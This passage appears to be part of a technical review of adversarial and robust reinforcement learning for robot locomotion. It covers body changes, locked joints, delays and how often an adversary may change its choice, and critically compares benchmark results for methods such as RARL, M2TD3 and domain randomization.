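RADIAL agents, trained only against tiny errors in their readings, showed some positive transfer. They did better than ordinary agents in five of the six kitchens when extra items were chosen to do harm. But they scored lower than ordinary agents in every kitchen without extra items, and training from varied starting states prepared agents far better for the added items. The experiment didn't alter the game's dynamics, so it can't show whether the benefit would extend to a heavier robot or a weaker motor.

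According to Zhang and colleagues, Mandlekar's group in 2017 and Pattanaik's group in 2018 trained agents on false readings but tested them mainly with altered physical parameters. Pattanaik's group reported that its agents tolerated such changes better on several tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. This is plausible because false readings cause wrong commands, which can have a similar effect to a weaker motor and take the agent into states it would otherwise rarely visit.

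The same training offered little protection against strong observation attacks. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a hopper with Pattanaik's method, and the most damaging attack reduced its reward to 291, compared with 636 for a hopper with ordinary training. The method also did worse than ordinary training on Walker2D, though somewhat better on Ant and HalfCheetah.

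## What about changed bodies, failed joints and delays?

A heavier torso changes how the hopper responds to forces, but not its limbs, joints or timing. Pushes and altered commands poorly imitate the effects of changing any of those three. If the robot loses a limb, the coverage condition doesn't make sense as written.

### A longer leg

A 10 kg robot stands on one straight leg, which is 50 cm long in the simulator but 5% longer in reality, so the real hip is 52.5 cm above the floor. If we put the simulated robot in the same state, with the same hip height and joint angles, its foot hangs 2.5 cm above the floor, so the robot falls. To hold it there, the adversary has to push up on the foot with 98 N, the robot's whole weight.

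If the leg is only 1% longer, the gap shrinks to 5 mm, but the adversary still needs 98 N. An error in mass is easier to imitate in this respect, because the required force shrinks with the error. If the real leg is shorter than the simulated one, the simulated foot would be inside the floor when the real robot stands, and the adversary would have to cancel the force the simulator applies to push it out.

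If all the legs are longer by the same amount, we can avoid most of this by comparing the real robot with a simulated one whose hip is 2.5 cm lower. Both then stand on the floor, and an agent that doesn't measure its height can hardly tell them apart. But if only one leg is longer, no single shift in height puts both feet in the right place.

In *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) took agents trained on normal bodies and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the most harmful body shapes. When the algorithm could change the length of each body part by up to 5%, it lengthened Walker2D's right leg and shortened its left, which cut the reward by 82%. The most harmful lengths for the four-legged Ant cut its reward by 60%. Changing the thickness by up to 5% did less damage to Walker2D and had no significant effect on Ant. Thickness mainly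 affects mass, since a part that is 5% thicker weighs about 10% more at the same density. A simulated humanoid was vulnerable to changes in both length and thickness, even at 1%.

These are worst cases from a search over roughly 1,400 shapes for Walker2D, so a random 5% change would probably do less harm. Azakami and colleagues also didn't retrain the agents, so the results show how fragile ordinary agents are but don't show whether training with an adversary would have helped. Training on altered bodies seems to help. *DMAP* (2022) shortened one of Ant's legs in stages until it was gone. The reward fell steadily, whichever leg it was, but agents trained with larger body changes were more robust.

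### A locked joint

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes two common hardware faults. A joint can lock, for instance because a gear breaks, or its motor can lose power, which may let the joint swing freely.

Let $q$ be the joint's angle, $I$ its inertia, $\tau$ the motor's torque and $\tau_{\text{load}}$ the torque from the weight and motion of the rest of the robot. With a disturbance $w$, the joint obeys

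$$I\,\ddot{q} = \tau + \tau_{\text{load}} + w$$

A locked joint doesn't accelerate, so the adversary has to supply $w = -(\tau + \tau_{\text{load}})$. Suppose a knee motor delivers 40 Nm to straighten the leg while the robot's weight bends it with 25 Nm. The adversary needs 15 Nm in the bending direction to hold the knee still. If the agent switches the motor off, the adversary needs 25 Nm in the other direction. If a landing then raises the load to 100 Nm with the motor still off, it needs 100 Nm.

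In the noisy game of Tessler and colleagues, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 is enough to imitate a complete loss of power. A locked joint requires a larger $\alpha$, because the adversary must hold the load as well as cancel the command. If the load exceeds the motor's maximum torque, no value of $\alpha$ is large enough. For smaller loads, an adversary with full control of one motor and no influence over the others would imitate a locked joint better than one that can alter every command slightly. *Saving the Limping* (2022) took a similar approach on a real four-legged robot by locking joints in software. The software could lock any joint at any moment, whereas a mechanical lock fits only some of them.

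In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained agents against an adversary that breaks joints. One of their robots is a three-fingered, nine-joint hand that has to turn a valve. Between rounds of training, a search breaks each joint in turn, keeps the failure that lowers the agent's performance most, then looks for the most harmful second failure. A broken joint sticks at a random angle and its sensor reads zero.

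The resulting agent coped with most pairs of broken joints, while an ordinary agent did much worse. The comparison in simulation is more informative than the one on the real hand, because in one real-hand test the ordinary agent couldn't turn the valve even with every joint working. Training failed unless Yang and colleagues told the agent which joints were broken. This makes sense, because an agent without that information has to find one behaviour that works for every failure.

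*FT-WBC* (2026) trains an agent to control a four-legged robot with an arm and to estimate which fault has occurred. The only faults in training were weakened motors, but the paper reports that the agent survived an average of 91.1% of simulated episodes across six cases of locked joints. Locked calf joints were the hardest, because the calf supports the body and lifts the foot clear of the ground. Performance clearly dropped without the fault estimate. Weakening a motor can't reproduce a locked joint, so the agent didn't succeed by having already met the same fault in training. Knowing which leg is unreliable may be useful whatever the fault is.

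### Offline agents with altered bodies

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares changes to joints with changes to the body. Its agents learn offline, without acting in the simulator, from a small recording of the normal robot and a large recording of an altered one. The method, DROCO, trains seven models on the small recording to predict the next state. When it learns from the altered robot's data, it lowers the estimated value of each step towards that of the worst of the seven predictions, in effect letting an adversary choose the next state from those seven.

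In the main test, the large recording came from a HalfCheetah whose back thigh joint could move through only 1% of its normal range. DROCO scored 67.4 on the normal robot, on a scale where an expert scores 100. An easy change to the joints lowered that score by 19.3%, to 54.4, while an easy change to thigh size lowered it by 42.1%, to about 39. The same change in size lowered the scores of two other offline methods by 62.4% and 78.9%, to about 30 and 10.

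Qiao and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the training data, which included a restricted joint but no changes in body size. Another possible reason is that the two changes weren't equally severe. The difficulty levels follow *ODRL* (2024), a benchmark that counts halving the range of some joints and halving the size of the finger bones both as easy changes for its robot hand, though they aren't necessarily equally difficult. The amount of data also matters. In a test with one of the other methods on the hopper, an easy change in body size lowered the score by 66.9% when the agent had a tenth of the data from the normal robot, but by only 21.8% when it had all of it.

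DROCO's robustness theorem covers only changes that move the next state by less than a fixed distance. A longer leg can break this condition, however small the extra length, because the real foot lands early and loses its downward speed within a single step, while the simulated foot keeps falling.

### A missing or added part

If the hopper's foot breaks off, the ankle's angle and velocity disappear from the state, which shrinks from 11 numbers to 9, and the agent has only two motors to command. Coverage requires $P(\cdot \mid s,a,w)$ to equal $P^{*}(\cdot \mid s,a)$, but they cannot be equal because $s$ is no longer a state of the real robot and the two distributions are over different sets.

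To compare them, the engineer needs a map $\varphi$ that assigns a simulated state to every real state $z$, and a rule for the missing command. Coverage then requires that for every $z$ and $a$, some allowed $w$ satisfies

$$P(\cdot \mid \varphi(z), a, w) = \text{the distribution of } \varphi(z') \text{ when } z' \sim P^{*}(\cdot \mid z, a)$$

For the hopper, $\varphi$ might fill in zero for the ankle's angle and velocity. The adversary would then have to hold the ankle still, cancel the foot's weight and its contact with the floor, and support the robot at the end of its lower leg. A different $\varphi$ would require different disturbances, so whether coverage holds depends partly on the map. Qiao and colleagues assume that both robots have the same states and actions, and note that their method would otherwise need such a map too.

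An added part causes a different problem if it moves. Suppose someone mounts a swinging arm on the robot and $\varphi$ leaves out the arm's joint angles. Two real states in which the arm is about to pull the robot in opposite directions can then map to the same simulated state, and no rule based on the simulated state alone can reproduce both pulls. An arm that stays still is easier to reproduce because it mainly adds mass.

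### A delay

Suppose each command reaches the motors $d$ steps late. The robot executes $a_{t-d}$ instead of $a_t$, so an action adversary can imitate the delay with

$$w_t = a_{t-d} - a_t$$

If commands run from −1 to 1, this difference can be as large as 2. Smooth commands require a smaller budget, such as about 0.25 for a 20 ms delay when the command swings smoothly between −1 and 1 twice a second. The noisy game can't fully cover even this case for any $\alpha$ below 1, because the adversary can't make the robot execute an old command of exactly 1 once the new command has dropped below 1.

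To reproduce the delay exactly, the adversary has to remember the last $d$ commands, but the rule $\mu(s,a)$ uses only the current state and command. If the agent is frozen and also uses only the current state, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where remembering the past doesn't let it do more harm. The return under the delay is then no lower than the worst case over rules without memory, provided the budget is large enough. Many robot agents do have memory, however. The agent that Cha and colleagues trained for the humanoid TOCABI uses its own previous command and a summary of earlier readings, so the adversary would need both as inputs.

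Training against pushes can even reduce tolerance of a delay. In the system $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$ from the earlier sections, the controller $u = -1.2x$ was the best at resisting disturbances. With a delay of one step, the loop becomes

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - 1.2\,x_{t-1}$$

and $x$ swings back and forth, with the swings growing by about 10% per step. The weaker controller $u = -0.4x$ remains stable with a delay of one or two steps and fails only at three. An adversary that pushes $x$ in a simulator without delays would lead the designer to choose the controller that fails first.

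Researchers disagree about whether random torques can stand in for delays. Campanaro and colleagues argue that they can, because a random torque makes a joint reach its target earlier or later than usual. But a joint under a random torque still responds immediately to a new command, while a delayed joint doesn't. *HiLo* adds a separate action delay because random torques don't account for slow responses. Cha and colleagues also added random delays of up to 10 ms to all the training methods they compared.

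### Agents trained with forces and tested on altered bodies

The most direct test of Pinto and colleagues' hypothesis for changed bodies would be to train a policy against their force adversary, then test it on a body with a longer leg or a missing part. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The closest published experiments use random disturbances instead of an adversary.

Campanaro and colleagues trained ANYmal C with random joint torques, then tested it in simulation with its knee motors shifted by up to 15 cm and with a robot arm on its back. With the arm attached and the body mass varied, adding constant torques raised the success rate by 61% compared with using only noise that varied over time. They argue that a constant torque also imitates errors in geometry, because it shifts the position where a joint settles. With a joint controller that applies 15 Nm per radian of error,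 a torque of 1.5 Nm shifts the joint by about 6 degrees. This moves the foot, as a longer leg would, but the joint's sensor measures the shift, whereas it would not detect a change in leg length.

Cha and colleagues changed the shape and mass of the simulated TOCABI's feet and made the ground soft and uneven. They commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 m/s for 60 seconds and tested three training runs per method. All three agents trained with domain randomization fell within 6 seconds. Of the three trained with Campanaro and colleagues' method, one fell after 12 seconds and another after 52. All three trained with state-dependent torques kept walking, at 0.47 m/s on average. The result is encouraging for training with disturbances, but it doesn't show how much the new feet mattered, because the ground changed too.

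### Training on many bodies

The alternative is to train one agent on many different bodies, which requires a common format for their joints. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) uses a list of joints long enough for most legged robots, and each robot uses only the entries it needs. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) instead describes each joint to the network by properties such as its axis and torque limits, so the number of joints can vary.

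LocoFormer trained on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels. In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested it on ten existing robots that it had not been trained on and measured progress towards a target on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for agents trained on each robot individually. It can use up to about 18 seconds of its own past to infer what body it has. An agent that received the robot's geometry but had a much shorter memory scored 0.78.

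A real four-legged robot running LocoFormer kept walking on three legs after one knee locked, and also adapted to stilts. Liu and colleagues say the locked knee wasn't part of training. But they varied the joint limits widely, and a locked joint is the extreme case of a narrow limit.

Bohlinger and Peters trained an agent on 50 robots and up to 10 million variations of them. When they left one robot out of training, the agent controlled unseen four-legged robots well, including one with a spine joint that no training robot had. It had more trouble with humanoids, one of which walked forwards reliably but often fell when turning or walking backwards. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) also found uneven transfer between humanoids when they had to stand up after a fall. Agents trained on six robots and tested on a seventh succeeded 72% of the time on one unseen robot but only 17%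 to 42% on each of the other six.

Training on more varied bodies seems to help. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 robots that differ in limb size, joint limits and the number of knees per leg. According to *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), increasing the diversity of bodies improves generalisation, but agents that rely on a description of their body need an accurate one. Wear, a payload or a modification can make the description wrong, so the paper's method estimates it from recent movements.

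All these agents maximise their average performance over the training bodies, so they have no worst-case guarantee, even for those bodies. Azakami and colleagues have so far used their search for harmful bodies only to attack trained agents, but it could also supply bodies for training, much as Yang and colleagues' search supplied broken joints.

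## Does it matter how often the adversary may change its choice?

A robot's mass normally stays the same for a whole episode, but most of the adversaries described so far choose again at every step. A designer who lets an adversary set the mass must therefore decide how often the adversary may change it, as well as the range it may choose from. The mass could stay constant, vary slowly as fuel burns off, or vary freely from step to step. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, call the first case static and the last dynamic. They point out that most deep robust methods train for the dynamic case, although applications usually call for the static one.

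### A cart of unknown mass

An agent pushes a cart with force $u$ and wants an acceleration of 1. The mass $m$ is either 1 or 2, and each step costs

$$\left(\frac{u}{m} - 1\right)^2$$

An agent without memory can't tell the two carts apart, so it has to use the same force on both. The ideal force is 1 for the light cart and 2 for the heavy one. Using 1 on the heavy cart gives a penalty of 0.25 per step, and using 2 on the light cart gives a penalty of 1 per step. The best compromise is $u = 4/3$, which gives a penalty of 1/9 per step with either mass, or 1.11 over ten steps.

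If the mass is fixed, an agent with memory does much better. It also starts with a force of 4/3, but it learns the mass from the first step's acceleration, which is 4/3 for the light cart and 2/3 for the heavy one. From then on it sets the force equal to the mass and incurs no further cost, so its total cost is 0.11.

If the adversary may change the mass at every step, knowing the last mass doesn't help the agent. For any force the agent chooses, one of the two masses gives a cost of at least 1/9. The adversary can keep the expected cost at 1/9 or more without seeing the force, by drawing the mass at random at each step, 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3.

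Now let the mass take any value from 1 to 2. One agent always pushes with 4/3. The other starts with 4/3 and then matches its force to the mass it measured in the previous step. Their highest possible costs over ten steps are:

| How the mass may change | Constant force of 4/3 | Force matched to the last measured mass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| By at most 0.1 per step | 1.11 | 0.19 |
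| Freely | 1.11 | 6.11 |

In the last row, the mass alternates between 2 and 1, so the second agent is wrong every time. Training against a freely changing mass therefore favours the constant force. The constant force's guarantee also holds for a cart whose mass never changes, but there the agent's penalty is ten times as large as necessary.

Some real changes are abrupt but rare, such as a robot dropping its load. If the mass falls once from 2 to 1, the matching agent's total cost rises by 1 to 1.11. Over ten steps, that is no better than the constant force's cost, but over a hundred steps it is a tenth of it. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) describes a related case, "partial stickiness", in which the adversary may delay a choice but must keep it once made.

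### When timing makes no difference

Iyengar proved that a constant model and a freely varying one have the same worst case if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the agent has no memory. In a rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, so it faces the same problem each time an agent without memory returns to a state. It can therefore repeat its earlier choice, and it gains nothing by changing it. Slow variation lies between these two extremes, so it has the same worst case.

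Grand-Clément shows that memory doesn't improve the agent's best guarantee for such sets either. In the cart example, a rectangular set would let the mass depend on the force, so the agent would learn nothing from the first push, with a force of 4/3, about what a push of 1 would do.

He also shows that if the set isn't rectangular but the adversary can change the model at every step, after seeing the state and the action, the agent's best guarantee is the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. For an uncertain mass, this larger set includes models where the mass changes with the state and the action.

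If the adversary has to choose before it sees the action, whether it matters how often it may change its choice can depend on whether it may fix a mixture of models. In the earlier example with two unlabelled actions and a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin every round guarantees a return of 2.37. If the labels are fixed, an agent that learns them in the first round gets 4.29. If the adversary can swap the labels every round, the agent can do no better than tossing a coin. The same is true if the adversary can fix a mixture in which each action succeeds half the time, because then there is nothing to learn.

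Physical constants rarely form rectangular sets, so how often the adversary may change its choice can matter even to an agent without memory. Suppose a cart at rest receives a forward push of 2 for one step and a backward push of 2 for the next. If its mass stays the same, the pushes cancel and the cart stops, whatever the mass is. If the mass changes from 1 to 2 between the pushes, the cart keeps moving at a speed of 1. An agent trained against a per-step adversary has to guard against outcomes like this, which no fixed mass can produce.

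### Searching for the worst fixed constants

Tanabe and colleagues designed their method, M2TD3, for constants that are unknown but fixed during an episode. Their examples are mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another and an arm that ages too slowly to change noticeably within an episode.

M2TD3 extends TD3, a standard algorithm in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates the return. M2TD3's critic also takes the constants $\omega$ as input, so $Q(s,a,\omega)$ estimates the return if $\omega$ stays fixed for the rest of the episode. The simulator keeps $\omega$ fixed within each episode and stores it with every recorded step.

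The algorithm also keeps five candidates for the worst constants. At each update, it finds the candidate with the lowest estimated return, averaged over a batch of recorded states. It then simultaneously adjusts the actor to raise this return and the candidate to lower it. If two candidates get too close together, or one is rarely the worst, the algorithm replaces a candidate with a random one. Early in training, it draws each episode's constants from the whole permitted range. Later, it draws them from around the candidates.

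M3DDPG, a method from 2019 for training several agents together, makes a different assumption about timing. The two critics learn to match different targets:

$$\text{M2TD3:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'), \omega) \qquad\qquad \text{M3DDPG:}\quad r + \gamma \min_{\omega'} Q(s', \pi(s'), \omega')$$

M2TD3's target keeps the same $\omega$ at the next step, whereas M3DDPG's has the adversary choose the worst constants again. Zouitine and colleagues classify M2TD3 as a method for the dynamic case, but its target fits Tanabe and colleagues' description better.

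M3DDPG builds on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, so Tanabe and colleagues also made a DDPG version of their own method, M2-DDPG. They tested the trained agents at ten evenly spaced values of one uncertain constant and recorded the lowest return, averaged over ten training runs:

| Task | M2-DDPG (constants fixed) | M3DDPG (worst case at every step) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 1,280 | 490 |
| Walker 1 | 1,190 | 890 |
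| HalfCheetah 1 | 2,240 | −130 |
| Hopper 1 | 538 | 414 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 649 | 109 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 80,900 | 80,000 |

Across 19 tasks, including some with two or three uncertain constants, M2-DDPG did better than M3DDPG on 17 and was close on the other two. Tanabe and colleagues conclude that M3DDPG was too conservative because it trained against a stronger adversary than necessary. But the timing of the adversary's choices may not explain the whole gap, because M2-DDPG searches with several candidates and their version of M3DDPG had only one. When they reduced M2TD3 from five candidates to one on InvertedPendulum 1, its worst-case return fell from 822 to 577.

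The actor in M2TD3 receives only the current state as input, so on the cart it would still push with 4/3 forever. Its only advantage is that it doesn't have to handle changes within an episode.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson's own method, IWOCS, trains only on fixed models. It first trains an ordinary agent on one model, then searches for the constants that harm that agent most and trains another ordinary agent for those. The combined policy follows whichever agent predicts the lowest return in the current state. The search and training repeat until the search finds nothing worse.

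IWOCS had an average worst-case score of 1.88 over 11 tasks, on a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. It beat M2TD3 on six of them. Most of its lead came from two hopper tasks, and its average without them is 1.08. IWOCS ignores an agent's estimate if a network trained on that agent's model predicted the latest state badly. This check is meant to exclude unfamiliar states, but it may also help identify the robot's actual constants, which would give IWOCS a little of the memory that M2TD3 lacks.

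### Limiting the speed of change

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, deal with slow variation, such as a pendulum whose rod loses mass or stretches as it wears. They limit how far the constants, written $\psi$, can move in one step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L$$

The adversary now chooses a change of size at most $L$ instead of choosing $\psi$ directly. What it can do next depends on the current $\psi$, so $\psi$ becomes part of the game's state. The three variants of the method differ in how much of this state the agent sees:

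- The oracle variant gives the agent $\psi$ itself. The underlying value iteration provably converges in this case, but a real robot often can't measure its own constants.
- The stacked variant adds the previous state and action to the agent's input. The agent can then partly infer $\psi$ from the last step, as the cart's agent inferred the mass.
- The vanilla variant gives the agent only the current state. An optimal policy of this form may not exist.

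The researchers added the time limit to M2TD3 and to RARL, and tested five robots with three uncertain constants each. They scaled the range of each constant to run from 0 to 1 and set $L$ to 0.001, so a constant needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. The table shows average scores on the same scale as before, with TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1:

| Training | Slowly varying constants, worst case | Fixed constants, worst case | Fixed constants, average |
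|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with oracle | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Time-constrained, vanilla | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Time-constrained, stacked | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Time-constrained, oracle | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The scores in the first column come from a test in which a new adversary with the same limit trained against each finished agent for five million steps. All three time-constrained variants clearly beat M2TD3, and the time limit raised RARL's score from −0.08 to 1.46. In another test, the constants changed at random up to 100 times faster than in training, and the time-constrained agents still did better than those trained with standard methods.

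The advantage largely disappears in the worst case with fixed constants. The vanilla variant beat M2TD3 on four of the five robots there, but on Ant it did no better than ordinary TD3. The oracle variant scored only 0.39, although it knew the constants exactly. The first and last columns are very similar. One possible explanation is that an adversary this slow rarely reaches the most harmful constants before the episode ends, so training and testing against it both resemble the average case more than the worst case.

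The stacked variant, which gives the agent the previous state and action, scored lower than the vanilla variant on average across the five robots only because of Humanoid. On that robot, the stacked variant scored −1.42 and the vanilla variant 4.02, with large differences between training runs. Over the other four robots, the stacked variant averaged 2.98 and the vanilla variant 2.62.

Later papers use variation over time in benchmarks and attacks. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test tasks, includes some where gravity, wind and limb lengths follow a fixed schedule during training. Gravity, for example, swings between its normal value and twice that. *TCRL* (2026) limits how fast false sensor readings can change. The limit adapts to the size of the previous disturbance, which lets the adversary build up a strong attack over several steps.

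### Learning a model that stays fixed

Recent theoretical work has returned to the static case, where memory is valuable. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) studies games in which the opponent must play the same way whenever it is in the same state. In some of these games, the agent can guarantee nearly the best possible result over a long horizon with a very simple strategy, playing one way for a random length of time and then switching permanently to another. In other games, any strategy that does as well must respond to the opponent's past moves.

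Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, proved a more general result for problems with finitely many states and actions. They judge policies by average reward per step over unlimited time. If a learning algorithm eventually performs as well as the best policy for whichever model in the set is true, it is also an optimal robust policy, even if the set isn't rectangular. For the cart, this means the average cost per step can fall to zero if the mass is fixed, compared with 1/9 if it varies freely.

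A learning algorithm can achieve an optimal long-run average and still perform poorly at first. A standard algorithm keeps trying actions that may be bad, so its total shortfall grows with time, typically with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and Si's alternative starts with the best policy for the worst model in the set, continually tests whether the observed transitions fit that model, and begins learning only if they don't. This keeps the expected total shortfall, measured against the best guaranteed average, below a fixed limit however long the task lasts.

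Whether such learning algorithms exist depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes. Wang and Si assume that in every model, the agent can get from any state that matters in the long run to any other. A robot that breaks when it falls doesn't meet this condition, because a single wrong guess about its load can end the task.

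## What happens in experiments when the test differs from the training disturbance?

Researchers train an agent with pushes, then test it with a heavier torso or on a slippery floor to see whether the training carries over. A good score can mislead in two ways. The agent may simply be better at the task than its competitors, in which case it will also outperform them on the unaltered robot. Even if the pushes do help, training directly on heavier torsos may help more, and an engineer who knows which change to prepare for could do that instead.

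### Pushes in training, new mass and friction in the test

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL agents for each task and 50 more with the same learning algorithm but no adversary. They then tested the agents with changes to the mass of the pendulum or of the other robots' torsos, and to the friction under the three robots that run or hop. The RARL agents earned more reward than those trained without an adversary under both kinds of change. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, they also did better for most combinations of new mass and friction values. Pinto and colleagues left the swimmer out of these tests because its mass and friction hardly affect how well it swims. The paper reports these results only in graphs.

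But RARL's average reward over the 50 runs was also higher on all four of the harder tasks with no disturbance and no change in the physics. The best single agents were closer. On Hopper the best ordinary agent earned 3,614 and the best RARL agent 3,590, so RARL's average was higher because its weaker runs did better than the ordinary agents' weaker runs. An ordinary agent that never learned to hop properly lowers the ordinary average at every torso mass, but it doesn't show how a competent hopper copes with a heavy torso. It would be fairer to compare only agents that do equally well on the normal robot.

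The study also didn't compare RARL with agents trained on varied masses. Pinto and colleagues discuss EPOpt, a 2016 method that varies physical constants during training and learns from the trajectories with the lowest reward, but their only baseline was ordinary training. Their experiment therefore shows that training with a force adversary can work better than ordinary training when the mass changes, but not that it can replace training on varied masses.

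### Tests over ranges of physical constants

*RRLS* added the missing comparison in 2024. It gave each of five simulated robots three uncertain constants, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass, and divided each range into ten values. This makes 1,000 versions of every robot. The researchers trained ten agents per method for five million steps, all with TD3 as the underlying algorithm, and recorded the lowest return over the 1,000 versions. Scores are on the scale from the previous section, with ordinary TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1:

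| Training | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean of the five | Same mean for average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Noisy action adversary | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −2.22 | −0.04 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

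The means depend heavily on HumanoidStandup, where the standard deviation between runs ranged from 1.5 to 4.1 across methods. Without HumanoidStandup, domain randomization averages 0.64, RARL 0.30 and the noisy action adversary −0.18. The paper's text says that RARL beat domain randomization on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but its table shows domain randomization ahead on all three.

M2TD3 and domain randomization had an advantage in this test because they trained on exactly the ranges the test covered. The ranges are also lopsided. The hopper's torso normally weighs 3.53 kg, but the range runs from 0.1 to 3.0 kg, so every hopper in the test has a lighter torso than normal. An action adversary can't imitate a lighter robot when the agent's command is already at its maximum, which may be one reason the action-robust agents did badly. It can't be the whole reason, because an adversary that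 fails to cover the test should leave the agent no better prepared than ordinary training, and these agents did worse. On Hopper, their average return over all versions was 340, compared with 733 for ordinary TD3, so the adversarial training itself must have done some damage.

By contrast, RARL's agents did almost equally badly on Hopper whatever the constants were, with a worst return of 170 and an average of only 276. Ordinary TD3 had a lower worst return, 69, but a much higher average, so few engineers would choose the RARL agent for its better worst case.

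### Did RARL's adversary use forces?

The RARL scores are evidence about mismatch only if the adversary applied forces to the robots. If it set their masses and friction coefficients instead, the agent trained on the same changes it was tested on. The paper describes RARL as a force method but says that the experiments used the three-constant ranges. The documentation from SuReLI, the group that publishes the benchmark's software, describes both options. In Ant, for example, a designer can choose either mass ranges or forces of up to 3 N on the torso and two front legs.

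The published scores also leave it unclear whether the adversary pushed the robot with a few newtons or controlled the constants. When the trained agents played against their own adversaries, the RARL agent scored −74 on HalfCheetah and the action-robust agent scored 10,990. A few newtons seem unlikely to do so much harm to a robot whose torso alone weighs 62 N, which suggests that the adversary controlled the constants. On Hopper, however, the RARL agent scored 1,040 against its adversary but averaged only 276 over the 1,000 versions. An adversary that could choose among those versions should have held the agent below that average. Until someone confirms which setting the researchers used, RARL's 0.33 shouldn't count as a measure of how well training against pushes prepares an agent for new masses.

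Tanabe and colleagues state in the M2TD3 paper that they adapted RARL so that its adversary chose the uncertain constants. RARL still did very badly. When both methods used DDPG, their own had a higher worst-case return than RARL on all 19 tasks, for instance 1,190 against 90 on Walker with uncertain friction. Both methods could encounter every test model during training, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference.

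Tanabe and colleagues blame the way RARL trains its two players in turn, and they illustrate the problem with a simple function:

$$f(x, y) = y^2 - x^2 + \alpha\, x y$$

The agent chooses $x$ to make $f$ large and the adversary chooses $y$ to make it small. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If the players take turns and each responds perfectly, the agent sets $x = \tfrac{\alpha}{2} y$ and the adversary then sets $y = -\tfrac{\alpha}{2} x$. With $\alpha = 3$ and a start at $y = 1$, the agent moves to 1.5, the adversary to −2.25, the agent to about −3.4 and the adversary to about 5.1. Each turn takes them further from the solution, as it does whenever $\alpha$ is above 2. In practice RARL takes only a limited number of learning steps per turn, which reduces the effect. But Tanabe and colleagues point out that each player still has to learn while its opponent keeps changing.

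Many later papers use RARL as a baseline. A low RARL score in those papers can mean that the training went wrong, not that forces were the wrong disturbance to train against.

The M2TD3 experiments also show that a well-chosen adversary doesn't always help. On two tasks with smaller ranges of friction, domain randomization had a better worst case than M2TD3, with 6,760 against 5,270 on HalfCheetah and 3,420 against 2,880 on Hopper. If a range is small enough for one policy to handle all of it well, searching for the worst constants adds little.

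### Two pendulums, twenty runs each

Lee and Lee ran the most careful cross-test so far. They trained each method 20 times on a cart that has to keep a pole upright. RARL's adversary could push the pole sideways with up to 2.5 N. In domain randomization, the pole's mass varied from a quarter to eight times its normal value and the cart's from half to double. Another set of agents had no adversary but felt a random push on the pole at every step. For the test, the researchers removed all adversaries and applied either a constant force of up to 6 N or one of 15 combinations of pole and cart mass. The table shows average costs, so lower is better:

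| Training | Normal pendulum | Constant force of 6 N | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DDPG) | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Probabilistic action adversary | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Noisy action adversary | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Force adversary with cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

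The table gives no evidence that RARL's adversary taught the agent anything, even about forces. RARL led on force and was mediocre on mass, as expected from specialization, but the ordinary agent matched it in every column. Only domain randomization, which trained the agent with randomized masses, had different results, with the best for changed masses and the worst for a constant force.

Some of the gaps may also be due to chance. Lee and Lee didn't test whether the difference between domain randomization and RARL was statistically significant, and they report the spread between runs for only some methods. For those methods, the standard deviation is about 20 in both kinds of test. If the other methods varied as much, the gap of 25 in the force test would be about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, but the gap of 10 in the mass test would be less than two.

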